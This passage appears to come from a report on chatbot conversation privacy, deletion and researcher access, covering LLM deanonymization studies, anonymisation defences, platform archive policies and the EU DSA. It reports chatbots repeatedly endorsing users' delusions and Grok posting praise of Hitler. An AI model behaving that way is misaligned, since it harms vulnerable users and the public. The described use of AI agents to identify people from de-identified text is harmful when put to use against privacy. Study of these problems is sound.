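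Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews and judged that they had named nine correctly. They could only check these matches by hand, so to get firmer numbers they tested 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 each. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so the success rate for careful users is probably lower.

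The best estimate for a broad release comes from *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), which tried to identify all 1,250 interviewees. It found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up in a repeat search, but it had no list of true identities to check them against. Scientists were easier to identify than other workers.

Ordinary chats could be safer than these interviews because no interviewer asks the user to describe a job, or riskier because one account may contain hundreds of conversations. If only 1 chat in 3,000 could be traced to its author, about a hundredth of the interview rate, a set of 20 million de-identified chats, the number OpenAI had to give the news publishers, would still contain nearly 7,000 traceable chats.

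### Removing names and changing facts

Wen and Li also tested defences. They had a model write 822 interviews based on facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, so the researchers could check the answers. The five best AI set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Wen and Li then ran standard name-removal software on 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had identified the person. At least one set-up could still identify the person in 85.3% of them. The software had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the clues were ordinary phrases about a person's role, projects and career.

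Removing names is still the usual protection for large public releases such as WildChat. *Trust No Bot* found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat and reported the sensitive examples to its maintainers, who have since removed them, according to *CLIOPATRA*. Removing names barely hinders the study of failures and keeps a casual reader from identifying people, but someone with an AI agent and a few dollars can still identify them.

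Replacing identifying facts with false ones worked better. The average success rate at identifying people fell from 75.1% to 34.2%, and in 44 of the 143 interviews no set-up could identify the person. But false facts can destroy the evidence of a model's mistake. If an editor changes the man's blood thinner to a vitamin, Claude's answer may become correct.

### Minimum group sizes

Dropping small groups of chats, as Anthropic's Clio does, hides each person among others as long as the group's description leaves out specific details. In *CanaryBench* (2026), a test on 3,000 invented chats, summaries that quoted examples leaked planted details in 50 of 52 groups. Requiring at least 25 chats per group and adding automatic redaction stopped the leaks.

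Minimum group sizes protect less well against a determined attacker. *CLIOPATRA* extracted the diagnosis from up to 65% of invented medical chats when a local copy of Clio processed small samples, and from 2% when Clio used Claude models on 100,000 chats. Subtraction can also reveal a hidden count. If a provider reports that 70 of 100 users showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, the remaining user must have shown high frustration.

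Rare failures may be left out because there are too few of them to form a group, but a provider can still publish their rate alone. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations and reports that requests breaking the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. These were users' requests rather than Claude's mistakes. If the rate refers to the whole sample, it represents five chats. With so few cases, the true rate could be a third as high or more than twice as high, but readers still learn that such requests occur and are very rare.

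### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces the hope that a crowd is large enough with a mathematical limit. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply it to chatbot conversations. Let x and x′ be two collections of chats that are identical except that one contains a single extra chat. Let M be the procedure that turns a collection into a published result, with some randomness built in. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

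Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

In words, adding or removing one person's chat can barely change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, e^ε is about 1.11, so a result with a 10% probability without the man's chat has at most about an 11% probability with it. This limit holds no matter what an attacker already knows or how good AI models become.

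To publish a count this way, a provider can add a random number to it. With ε = 0.1, a standard method adds a number between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time. A true count of 100 dangerous answers would usually be published as a number between 70 and 130, which is still useful, but readers couldn't reliably tell a true count of three from zero.

The limit also weakens for people with many chats. If the definition protects one chat at ε = 0.1, someone with 50 chats in the collection has protection only at ε = 5, which allows a probability to change by a factor of almost 150. A provider can fix this by limiting how much each user contributes, but this means discarding some chats from people who have many.

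Urania, a system from Google Research, produces descriptions as well as counts. It groups the chats, adds noise to the group sizes and skips any group whose noisy size is too small. For each remaining group, a model picks keywords from a prepared list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes a summary from the most frequent keywords without seeing any chats. These summaries could teach researchers a lot about what people use chatbots for. But if Claude makes an unfamiliar kind of mistake, the list may have no keyword for it. Even if the list does, the keyword for a rare mistake will probably not be frequent enough to be used in the summary.

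### Synthetic copies

A provider could have a model write new chats that resemble the real ones and release those instead, but the new chats could still reveal who the real people are. People who tried to tell Wen and Li's invented interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing, yet AI models could name the real person behind almost half of the invented ones. The researchers had deliberately included facts about those people, so copies with invented circumstances would be much safer. Wen and Li decided not to publish their transcripts and plan to let other researchers run tests through a controlled service.

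Synthetic chats can supply realistic questions for testing current models, but they are poor evidence of past failures because the model that generates the chat also writes the replies. A synthetic chat in which Claude approves a dangerous painkiller does not show that Claude ever did so, and the generating model might correct a real mistake without anyone noticing.

### Secure research rooms

In a secure research room, approved researchers work with sensitive records on a controlled computer system, and staff check anything the researchers take out. METR worked under a similar arrangement during its six days with OpenAI's agent transcripts. A secure room is the best of these safeguards for finding rare failures, because a researcher who notices one odd answer can read everything that led to it. However, a few strangers still read private text, and the provider usually decides whom to admit.

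Who receives the data may also matter legally. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, let a company judge anonymity separately for each recipient, based on what that recipient can do. The test is whether anyone could single out a person's record, link it to other information about that person or infer something about them.

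In a stricter version, researchers ask questions about chats without reading them. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. The teams wrote questions, such as whether Claude pushed back on the user, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per team. The teams received only descriptions and sizes of the resulting groups. Anthropic could object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but otherwise had no control over the teams' findings. The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

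According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a group at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results, with $1,000 of Claude credits, and failed. *CLIOPATRA* objects that this audit assumed a weaker attacker than *CLIOPATRA* does. Anthropic considers the stronger kind of attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It still plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will make rare failures harder to see.

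The pilot was better suited to studying how people use Claude than how often Claude fails. Anthropic's researchers reword their questions over several weeks, but the outside teams had to practise on WildChat. Some questions that worked there produced misleading groups when applied to Claude's users, and nobody could read the chats to find out why. Anthropic also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where it behaved well. The company has not validated questions about the model's behaviour and advises against using the group descriptions to measure how common harms are. Multiple-choice questions with a "nothing notable" option would be more reliable.

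### Labels without text

Researchers can release judgments about each message while keeping the messages private. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) covers 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, apparently the same donors as in the earlier study by Moore's team. A language model marked whether each message endorsed a delusion, and the researchers are releasing those yes-or-no labels without the messages' text or times.

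The labels were enough to study how delusions persisted. Mehta and colleagues used a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades as the conversation continues. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within a single reply. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took about two and a half replies to halve and was the largest influence over whole conversations. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it. These findings are evidence about the order of events and do not prove that one message caused another.

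Other researchers can use the labels to test a different statistical model, but they cannot correct the labels. In a check, a majority of human readers agreed with the software on only 75% of the chatbot messages it had marked as delusional. If that rate held throughout, about 15,000 of the 59,822 marked messages were mislabeled. Researchers also cannot use the labels to study how often the chatbot corrected the user, because they record only whether a message endorsed a delusion.

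The safeguards leave different failures open to study:

| Safeguard | Failures that outsiders can study | Failures they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Names removed | Almost any failure visible in the text | Mistakes about the people or places removed |
| Facts changed | Flattery, tone, refusals | Bad advice that depended on the changed facts |
| Minimum group sizes | Common failures that someone has asked about | Rare failures, and mistakes spread across many topics |
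| Differential privacy | How often a known failure occurs, if cases outnumber the noise | New kinds of failure, and known ones with only a few cases |
| Synthetic copies | How current models handle similar questions | What the original model said |
| Secure room with readable text | Rare and unexpected failures, including long sequences | Failures in records that the provider leaves out |
| Questions without readable text | Known behaviours across many chats | Failures that the wording of the question does not catch |
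| Labels without text | The order and frequency of labelled behaviour | Anything that nobody labelled |

### Whether early deletion protects people better

After a provider erases every copy of a chat, nobody can leak it, demand it in court or work out who wrote it. No other safeguard protects a user that completely, and the advantage grows with time because people become easier to identify. Li points out that more of the scientists will become identifiable as they publish the work they described. AI models are also getting better at identifying people. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 42% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95%. People in a collection that looks safe on the day of its release may be easy to identify two years later, and withdrawing the collection may be impossible, as AOL found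 after three days.

But a 30-day limit doesn't protect users during those 30 days. Zaman and Garimella found most of the clues to a user's country and gender in the first 5% of the history. For someone who has chatted steadily for two years, that is about five weeks, so a company that kept only the latest month could still guess both well. During that month, strict limits on access protect users more than the deletion date does.

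Deletion also removes the evidence of every kind of failure in the table, unless someone studies the chats first. A provider could reduce that loss by moving a small random sample into a secure room and erasing the rest on schedule. If it kept 1 chat in 1,000, a user with 500 chats would have about a 40% chance of at least one being in the sample. A service with a billion chats a month would keep a million of them, including about 100 examples of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 chats. The sample would be good for finding and counting failures, but it would almost never contain a user's whole history or the chat that a family or a court was looking for.

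## How other platforms treat deleted and archived content

Social networks, search engines and web archives have dealt with deleted material for much longer than chatbot companies have. They differ in whether the content was public, who may delete it, whether a copy survives and who may study that copy. Unlike chats, most of the material they hold was posted for others to read.

### Posts on X

When someone deletes a post on X, formerly Twitter, researchers who saved a copy through the company's API must delete it too. X's *Developer Policy* applies the same rule to posts made private and posts from suspended accounts. Twitter's *Developer Policy* already had much the same rules in 2017. If researchers lose their API access, X gives them ten business days to delete everything they got through it.

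X's rule lets people withdraw posts they regret, and it applies even to archives kept for public bodies. CivicPlus, which archives social media for such bodies, says in its *User Privacy Restrictions On X (Twitter) Content FAQs* that it must remove X content from a customer's archive once it receives notice. But the rule makes no exception for suspended propaganda accounts, so a researcher studying propaganda has to delete the posts that X itself judged bad enough to remove.

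Researchers can't freely pass on the text of X posts. They mostly share post IDs, which a colleague can use to fetch any posts that X still has. X allows small transfers of full posts, but the limit is 500 a day in its policy and 50,000 on its *Restricted use cases* page.

Some researchers have found partial ways to work around the deletion of posts. The data published with *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation, include the timing of each tweet and the reactions to it but no text, so others can rerun the analysis but cannot read the tweets. Before each new release of *SURGE* (2026), a collection of social media posts, its maintainers check every post and remove the text of any that are no longer available. Anyone who wants to reproduce an earlier result therefore needs the release it was based on.

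Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, reviewed 50 political science papers that analysed the content of tweets. Researchers had shared neither tweet IDs nor text for 60% of the papers, and had shared the text for almost a quarter. Twitter did not allow researchers to share the text, but doing so gives others their best chance of checking the results.

### Politicians' deleted tweets

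In 2010 the Open State Foundation, a Dutch group, started Politwoops, a website that republished tweets politicians had deleted. The Sunlight Foundation, an American nonprofit, launched a US version in May 2012. Within days Twitter warned that the site broke its rules "on a fundamental level", then relented when Sunlight explained its purpose, as the project's leader recalled in the Daily Dot.

In 2015 Twitter reversed its position and cut off sites that saved politicians' deleted tweets. It cut off the American site first and the remaining sites, in 30 countries, on 21 August, according to *Website that save politicians' deleted tweets suspended* (2015). Benton's *Twitter effectively shuts down Politwoops* quotes a company statement that Twitter honoured users' expectation of privacy "whether the user is anonymous or a member of Congress". eTeknix's *Twitter Shuts down All Remaining Branches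 of Politwoops And Diplotwoops* reports the company's argument that "deleting a tweet is an expression of the user's voice", along with a reply from Jules Mattsson, who ran the British site. He said that politicians were happy to campaign on social media, and that without a lasting record it would become "a one-way tool".

Mattsson had the better argument about politicians, since voters have a claim to know what their representatives said in public, but Twitter's argument is much stronger for everyone else. Fortune's *Twitter Restores Controversial Account That Archives Deleted Politician Tweets* (2015) reported that the company had restored access by the end of December. Twitter had told Sunlight from the start that its terms forbade such an archive, so Politwoops could operate only while the company chose to make an exception.

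### How collections of posts shrink

Posts disappear fastest when they are new. For *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), researchers saved the tweets from one second of every hour for a day, about 4,500 each time, and later checked which were still available. After 24 hours, 6.1% were gone, and after ten days, 10.8%. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) reports that up to 30% of a collection can disappear within four years, but that the text of the remaining tweets is largely representative.

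Tweets on controversial subjects disappear more often. Bastos (2021), in *This Account Doesn't Exist*, found that 33% of tweets from the last days of the Brexit referendum campaign had disappeared, compared with an average of 4% in earlier studies. Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, compared subjects using a 1% sample of tweets that the Internet Archive had saved as people posted them and published with the deleted ones included. In October 2021, Elmas tried to collect the same tweets from Twitter again. Of a random set from 2020, 61% were still available, compared with 70% of tweets about the iPhone and 15% of tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose promoters Twitter had banned by the tens of thousands.

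These losses changed the political balance of what remained. Elmas scored users from −5 to 5, with positive scores for those who leaned Republican, and the average for the random set fell from 0.15 to −0.23. In a collection of tweets about immigration, 45.6% of those depicting immigrants as threats survived, compared with 65.5% of those depicting them as victims. A researcher who started with equal numbers of each would end up with 41% depicting threats and 59% depicting victims. The remaining tweets still depicted immigrants most often as threats.

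Küpfer looked at tweet collections that political scientists had used. An average of 78% of tweets were still available in ordinary collections, but only 36% in those about sensitive subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. Küpfer then tried to repeat a study of violent tweets around the 2020 US election and could retrieve only 35,552 of its 215,923 tweets, or 16%. The original study had found that violent tweets were more likely to target women politicians, but that effect was close to zero in the surviving tweets.

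When Küpfer reweighted the remaining posts to match the original mix of party and gender, the estimate for women was again compatible with the original, though much less certain. Küpfer could make this correction because the first study had reported those proportions. Providers could help later researchers by publishing the make-up of a month's chats before erasing them.

Elmas traced 54% of the missing tweets to accounts that Twitter had suspended and 34% to users deleting their own tweets. Most of the rest came from accounts that had become private.

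The pattern is similar on TikTok. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) set up a test account during the German election campaign of early 2025 and saved every video that TikTok recommended to it. By 4 March, 23% of the videos were no longer available. 54% of the political videos were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Some of the missing videos had more than a million plays.

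Researchers can lose far more data to access restrictions than to deletion. *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks* (2025) describes an attempt to retrieve 11.4 million tweets by members of parliaments. Of the first 10,000, 8,616 still existed in April 2023, so deletion had removed about 14%. Twitter then changed its API policy, which made the rest of the 11.4 million too expensive to fetch.

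### Reddit and the Pushshift archive

Posts on Reddit's advice forums resemble chatbot conversations more than most social media posts do. People describe their marriages, illnesses and debts there, usually under invented names, and some delete the post once they have an answer. For years a separate service, Pushshift, copied Reddit's posts and comments and let anyone search them. Its collection went back to 2005, and more than 1,700 scholarly articles cited it, according to Xpoz (2026), a company that sells access to social media data.

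The Pushshift archive often kept messages after their authors had deleted them from Reddit. Reagle's *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* explains that users had to make a separate request to have these copies removed, and that Pushshift was slow to act on such requests. Some people used the archive specifically to read what others had deleted, which Reddit gave as one of its reasons for cutting Pushshift off in May 2023. Reddit had also just announced that it would charge for its API, so it had a financial reason as well as a privacy reason to end Pushshift's access. In June it let Pushshift resume, but only for verified moderators, the volunteers who police Reddit's forums.

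Like X, Reddit now requires researchers who collect data directly from the site to delete their copy of anything that disappears from it. In a guide for researchers, Barget recommends clearing stored data every 48 hours. Reddit also runs a research programme with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* puts the number of participants in the dozens. Paying customers have also lost access to older material. Since 28 August 2026, Brandwatch (2026), which sells social media analysis, has offered only 13 months of Reddit data.

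Old Reddit posts still circulate in unofficial copies despite Reddit's restrictions. According to Ecosyste.ms' *arctic_shift*, a project still active in January 2026 offers Reddit data as large downloads to anyone, including researchers. The restrictions have mainly affected researchers who need their university's approval and cannot rely on a source that Reddit has not authorised.

### What replaced CrowdTangle

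CrowdTangle showed which public posts were getting the most reactions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, bought it in 2016 and made it free. In 2020 Kevin Roose, the columnist who later had the long conversation with Bing, used its data to run an automated Twitter account listing each day's most popular link posts from US pages. Right-wing commentators and partisan outlets regularly topped the list, which embarrassed Facebook's executives, according to CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*.

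Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) reported that dozens of organisations had asked Meta to wait until January. Meta replied that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture and that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was more comprehensive. This is partly true, because CrowdTangle counted reactions but could not show how many people had seen a post, while the new library shows views and comments.

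But the library launched with tight limits on exporting data, no direct links to posts and no way to follow a post's performance over time. It is also closed to most news organisations. Tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle, while Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool* put the number of researchers using the library at several hundred. A Canadian project described in *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) collected Facebook posts from early 2022 until the day CrowdTangle closed. It stopped because its software could not work inside Meta's sealed system.

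The library has improved since. Bekavac and Mayer saved what Instagram recommended to a test account in 2024 and found that 49% of the posts came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, then the minimum for full access. Meta has lowered the minimum to 100 followers, which would exclude only 2.5% of those posts. Researchers still don't receive many of the labels Instagram attaches to a post, including some that appear to record content warnings or reduced distribution, so they can read the post but can't see what Meta did about it.

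Meta also erases researchers' search results from the library's workspace every 30 days, so that posts deleted from Facebook or Instagram do not remain there. Meta's *Data deletion* advises researchers to run their searches again and warns that the results will not match exactly. Researchers can keep their code and graphs, and approved research into risks in the EU is exempt from the erasure.

When Meta takes down a network of fake accounts that work together to influence public debate, it keeps data from the network in an archive for qualified researchers. X's general rule would require researchers to delete the same kind of material. Meta's archive is the better example to follow for model failures, because researchers can still study harmful posts after the public loses access to them. However, Meta decides which networks the archive includes.

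### War footage on YouTube

During the war in Syria, residents and activists uploaded videos of air strikes and their victims to YouTube. In August 2017, YouTube's new automated system for finding extremist material began removing such footage and closing some of the channels that had posted it. YouTube restored some videos after complaints, but many of the people who had filmed the footage could not appeal because they were dead, in hiding or locked out of their accounts.

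The Syrian Archive had been downloading footage since 2014. Archivists of such evidence record where each video came from and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that others can later check that the file is the one the archivists saved. The Archive's material supported a criminal complaint that human rights groups filed in Germany in 2020 about sarin attacks in Syria. Videos posted on social media also helped the International Criminal Court's prosecutor obtain an arrest warrant in 2017 for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of executing prisoners.

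In 2020 Human Rights Watch looked up 5,396 pieces of social media content that its own reports had cited and found that 619 of them, or 11%, were no longer available. It wanted an independent body to preserve removed material that might be evidence and give investigators controlled access to it, but it did not ask platforms to leave every violent video online. Suzanne Adams's estate similarly needed access to OpenAI's records. Syrian activists had an advantage over the estate because anyone who found a video before YouTube removed it could save a copy without asking the company.

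### Wikipedia and advertising archives

Wikipedia keeps old text by design. Every edit creates a new version of the page, and readers can open earlier versions and compare them. Contributors publish under a licence they cannot revoke, so they have no general right to withdraw what they wrote.

On the English Wikipedia, administrators, who are experienced volunteers, can delete a whole page or hide particular versions of it. A public log normally shows who did this, when and why, and other administrators can still read the removed text. For serious privacy problems, such as the posting of someone's home address, a much smaller group can hide the text from administrators too, and a private log records this. Outsiders can therefore usually tell that something is missing, even when they cannot read it.

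Chatbot providers publish nothing comparable. They could release a monthly count of deleted chats, broken down by model version and reason for deletion, without disclosing what the chats said. Researchers would then know how many chats were missing, but not how many failures those chats contained.

Advertising archives have fixed retention periods. Meta keeps ads about politics and social issues in its public Ad Library for seven years, with estimates of their cost and audience. EU law requires the largest platforms to keep every ad available for a year after it last ran. Advertisers cannot shorten these periods. However, when a platform removes an ad for breaking the law or its own rules, the archive required by EU law gives the reason for the removal but omits the ad itself, so researchers lose the text of the worst examples.

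### The Internet Archive

Much of the web disappears without anyone trying to hide it. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, provides addresses for readers to download the text themselves. In August 2026, only 36% of the pages could still be downloaded, and 5% still had exactly the same text. Of the pages saved in February 2013, 19% were still there.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. Site owners can ask the Archive to exclude their pages from public view. For years the Archive also obeyed robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a site automated programs should skip, even for pages it had already saved. Someone who bought an abandoned web address could therefore hide the previous owner's pages by adding a few lines to the file. The Archive began moving away from this practice in 2016 and 2017.

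The archived ChatGPT links that journalists and researchers have studied are all on OpenAI's web addresses, so OpenAI could ask the Archive to exclude them. If the Archive agreed, outsiders would lose one of the largest public records of what ChatGPT says.

Sites have also begun to block the Archive from making new copies. In August 2025 Reddit said it would limit the Wayback Machine to its home page because AI companies had been taking Reddit's posts from the archived copies. The New York Times and The Guardian have restricted the Archive's access for similar reasons. Scraping by AI companies has made it harder to preserve public evidence, including posts about what their own models did.

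### Search engines' query logs

Search logs are the closest parallel to chats. People type questions about symptoms and debts into a search box, expecting nobody else to read them, and the company keeps a record. In 2007 Google announced that it would anonymise its logs, which it had previously kept indefinitely, after 18 to 24 months. Europe's privacy regulators pressed for a shorter period, and Google settled on 18 months that June. In 2008 the regulators said that six months should normally be enough, and Google cut the period for IP addresses to nine months. Yahoo cut its period to 90 days that year but returned to 18 months in 2011.

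These limits mostly apply to data that link a search to a person. Google removes part of the IP address after nine months and the cookie data that identify a browser after 18 months, but it can keep the words of the search. This protects privacy better for searches than it would for chats, because a search is usually only a few words long, although AOL's release showed that even searches can identify someone.

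Courts protected search queries more firmly than they have protected chats. In 2006 the US government demanded search data from Google to help defend a law on children's access to pornography. Judge James Ware ordered Google to hand over 50,000 web addresses but not the 5,000 queries the government wanted, partly because of users' privacy. Two decades later the news publishers suing OpenAI got 20 million conversations from the company. The cases differ because the government was not suing Google and had other sources, whereas OpenAI's chats bear directly on the claims against it.

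Outsiders see search behaviour mainly in aggregate. Google Trends uses a sample of searches to show how a term's popularity changes, and leaves out terms that few people use. This data was enough for Marthews and Tucker to study searches after the Snowden revelations. Microsoft has also released about a million individual, anonymised questions from Bing's logs, but not the histories of the people who asked them.

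Google Flu Trends shows the weakness of relying on totals. From 2008 Google used the frequency of certain searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. In the winter of 2012–13 its estimate was about twice the official count of doctor visits. David Lazer and colleagues examined the failure in *Science* in 2014 but could not fully reconstruct it because Google had never published the search terms. They could tell the estimate was wrong only because doctors had counted patients separately. Nobody outside the AI companies has a separate count of bad chatbot answers, so a similar error in OpenAI's or Anthropic's totals could go unnoticed.

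### Grok's deleted replies

Grok answers users privately in its app and publicly on X when they mention its account. On 8 July 2025, the X account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted many of the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

By then, users and journalists had taken screenshots, so the deletion did little to hide what had happened. Four days later xAI apologised and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. Outsiders could check part of this explanation because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, and they saw that the company had removed a line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them.

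The public record was still incomplete. People saved the most shocking replies, so their copies don't show how often Grok behaved normally during those 16 hours. @GrokSet, the collection of Grok threads mentioned earlier, covers that July, but it can include the deleted replies only if someone copied them in time. xAI had also bought X that March, so the company whose model had failed controlled the platform's rule on deleted posts. That rule required researchers who had saved the replies through the API to erase them. X's policy also requires researchers to get the company's written permission before publishing findings about rule-breaking content they got through the API.

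If Grok said similar things in its app, each user saw only their own conversation, and nobody else could take a screenshot.

### What carries over to chats

| Content | Was it public? | Who may delete it? | Does a copy survive? | Who may study the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts | Mostly | Author or X | In screenshots and some archives; API users must delete theirs | Anyone who can find one |
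| Reddit posts | Mostly | Author; moderators and Reddit can remove them | In Pushshift and unofficial archives | Moderators through Pushshift; anyone through unofficial copies |
| Facebook and Instagram posts | Some | Author or Meta | Rarely; Meta keeps data from removed influence networks | Approved researchers |
| YouTube videos | Mostly | Uploader or YouTube | If someone downloaded it first | Whoever the archive admits |
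| Wikipedia text | Yes | Administrators | Usually, hidden from readers | Administrators |
| Ads in public archives | Yes | Platform, if the ad breaks rules | For one or seven years | Anyone |
| Archived web pages | Yes | Site owner can ask for exclusion | Until the Archive excludes it | Anyone |
| Search queries | No | User or company | Often, with identifiers removed | Company staff; others mostly see totals |
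| Chats | No, unless shared | User or provider | Sometimes, if flagged, reviewed or exported | Provider's staff and courts; others by invitation or donation |

Research on Twitter gives good reason to expect that the chats people delete differ from those they keep, but it does not show how they differ. Suspended accounts caused most of the losses on Twitter, whereas chats mostly disappear through users' own choices. Embarrassment therefore probably matters more than politics for chats, and researchers cannot simply apply Twitter's figures to them.

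With CrowdTangle, Pushshift and Politwoops, outsiders built years of work on access that a company later withdrew. Research on AI chats faces the same risk, because Anthropic's pilot with outside research teams and OpenAI's invitation to METR also depend on the companies' goodwill.

Arguments that rely on content having been public don't apply to private AI chats. Politwoops was defensible because politicians had addressed the public, and the Syrian Archive was defensible because activists wanted the world to see their footage. The man who asked Claude about a painkiller wasn't writing for an audience and doesn't owe the public an explanation.

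Claude's answers come from a commercial product used by millions of people, and the public has about as much interest in seeing them as in seeing a company's advertisements. An advertising archive can publish an ad and report only totals about its audience. A chat provider cannot separate answers from users' information as easily, because an answer such as "yes, ibuprofen is fine with your blood thinner" also reveals what the user asked and what medicine they take.

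On most of these platforms, outsiders could copy content before anyone deleted it, whereas only the user and the provider can copy a private chat.

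## Which laws give outsiders access, and to what

The four views of deletion also differ over who should decide what a provider keeps and who may read it. So far the companies have mostly decided, and courts have occasionally overruled them. In the European Union, a regulator will soon be able to give researchers access to some of the companies' records. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms.

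The label applies to search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search features in the six months to 30 September 2026. OpenAI must now assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to users' physical and mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It has until January 2027 to comply, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue if it doesn't.

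### Article 40, step by step

Suppose a psychologist at a German university wants to read chats in which ChatGPT made a user's delusion worse. Article 40(4) of the DSA lets a vetted researcher (one approved by a regulator) obtain data the company does not publish.

The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose her funding. She must show that she needs the data, explain how she will protect it and promise to publish her results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, adds that some civil society groups count as research organisations if they do scientific research. A journalist or bereaved parent outside such an organisation cannot apply for data this way.

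Her project must study a systemic risk in the EU or the company's measures against one. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists "serious negative consequences to personal physical and mental well-being" among these risks, which fits her subject well.

She applies through an online portal, either to the German regulator or directly to the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish regulator decides in both cases, because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives it 80 working days to send OpenAI a "reasoned request" for the data or tell her why it will not. It can take longer if it gives reasons.

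The request sets the dates and conditions of access. It might require OpenAI to send a researcher the chats, or require her to read them in a secure research room whose operator logs what she does. She cannot show them to peer reviewers or use them for a second project without applying again. These limits protect users but make her findings hard to check. OpenAI cannot impose its own deletion rules on her copy unless the request includes them. X and Meta have imposed such rules on researchers for years.

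OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes, and it can do so only on the grounds that it has no access to the data or that sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. If OpenAI still disagrees, it can propose mediation at its own expense, but the regulator does not have to take part. If each step took as long as the rules normally allow, the psychologist would wait nearly eight months.

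The procedure is also new. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, but in May 2026 the regulators were still meeting companies to prepare the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) warned of legal, technical and organisational barriers. Nobody has yet tested the procedure on ChatGPT, because OpenAI's duties have not begun.

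### Whether a conversation counts as search

The psychologist's first difficulty is that a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him can talk to ChatGPT for months without the service searching the web. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is "a hybrid service" because it can answer users' questions in several ways, "including by searching the web". That reasoning explains why the Commission could designate ChatGPT, but not how much of the service the designation covers.

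Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the DSA's coverage of ChatGPT narrowly. The DSA should apply if a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. OpenAI's wording fits this reading. Its user count covers only "ChatGPT search", and a spokesperson told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*). MLex reported that EU lawmakers have asked the Commission whether it regards search and conversation as one service or two.

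In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest that the DSA could cover conversations, because it requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, which points the other way. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) considers the designation defensible but notes that the DSA was built for services that distribute other people's content. He also wants reviewers to examine how people in the EU actually use ChatGPT.

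The broader reading makes more sense in practice, because one conversation can contain both functions. If ChatGPT searches for evidence that the neighbours are spying in its tenth reply, a researcher needs the first nine to understand the tenth. But the regulators or a court will have to settle this, and Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in court. Until then, the psychologist would have a stronger case if she asked only for conversations that included a web search. Her sample would leave out people whose conversations never included one, so she could not say how common the problem was among all users.

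### Private chats and erased chats

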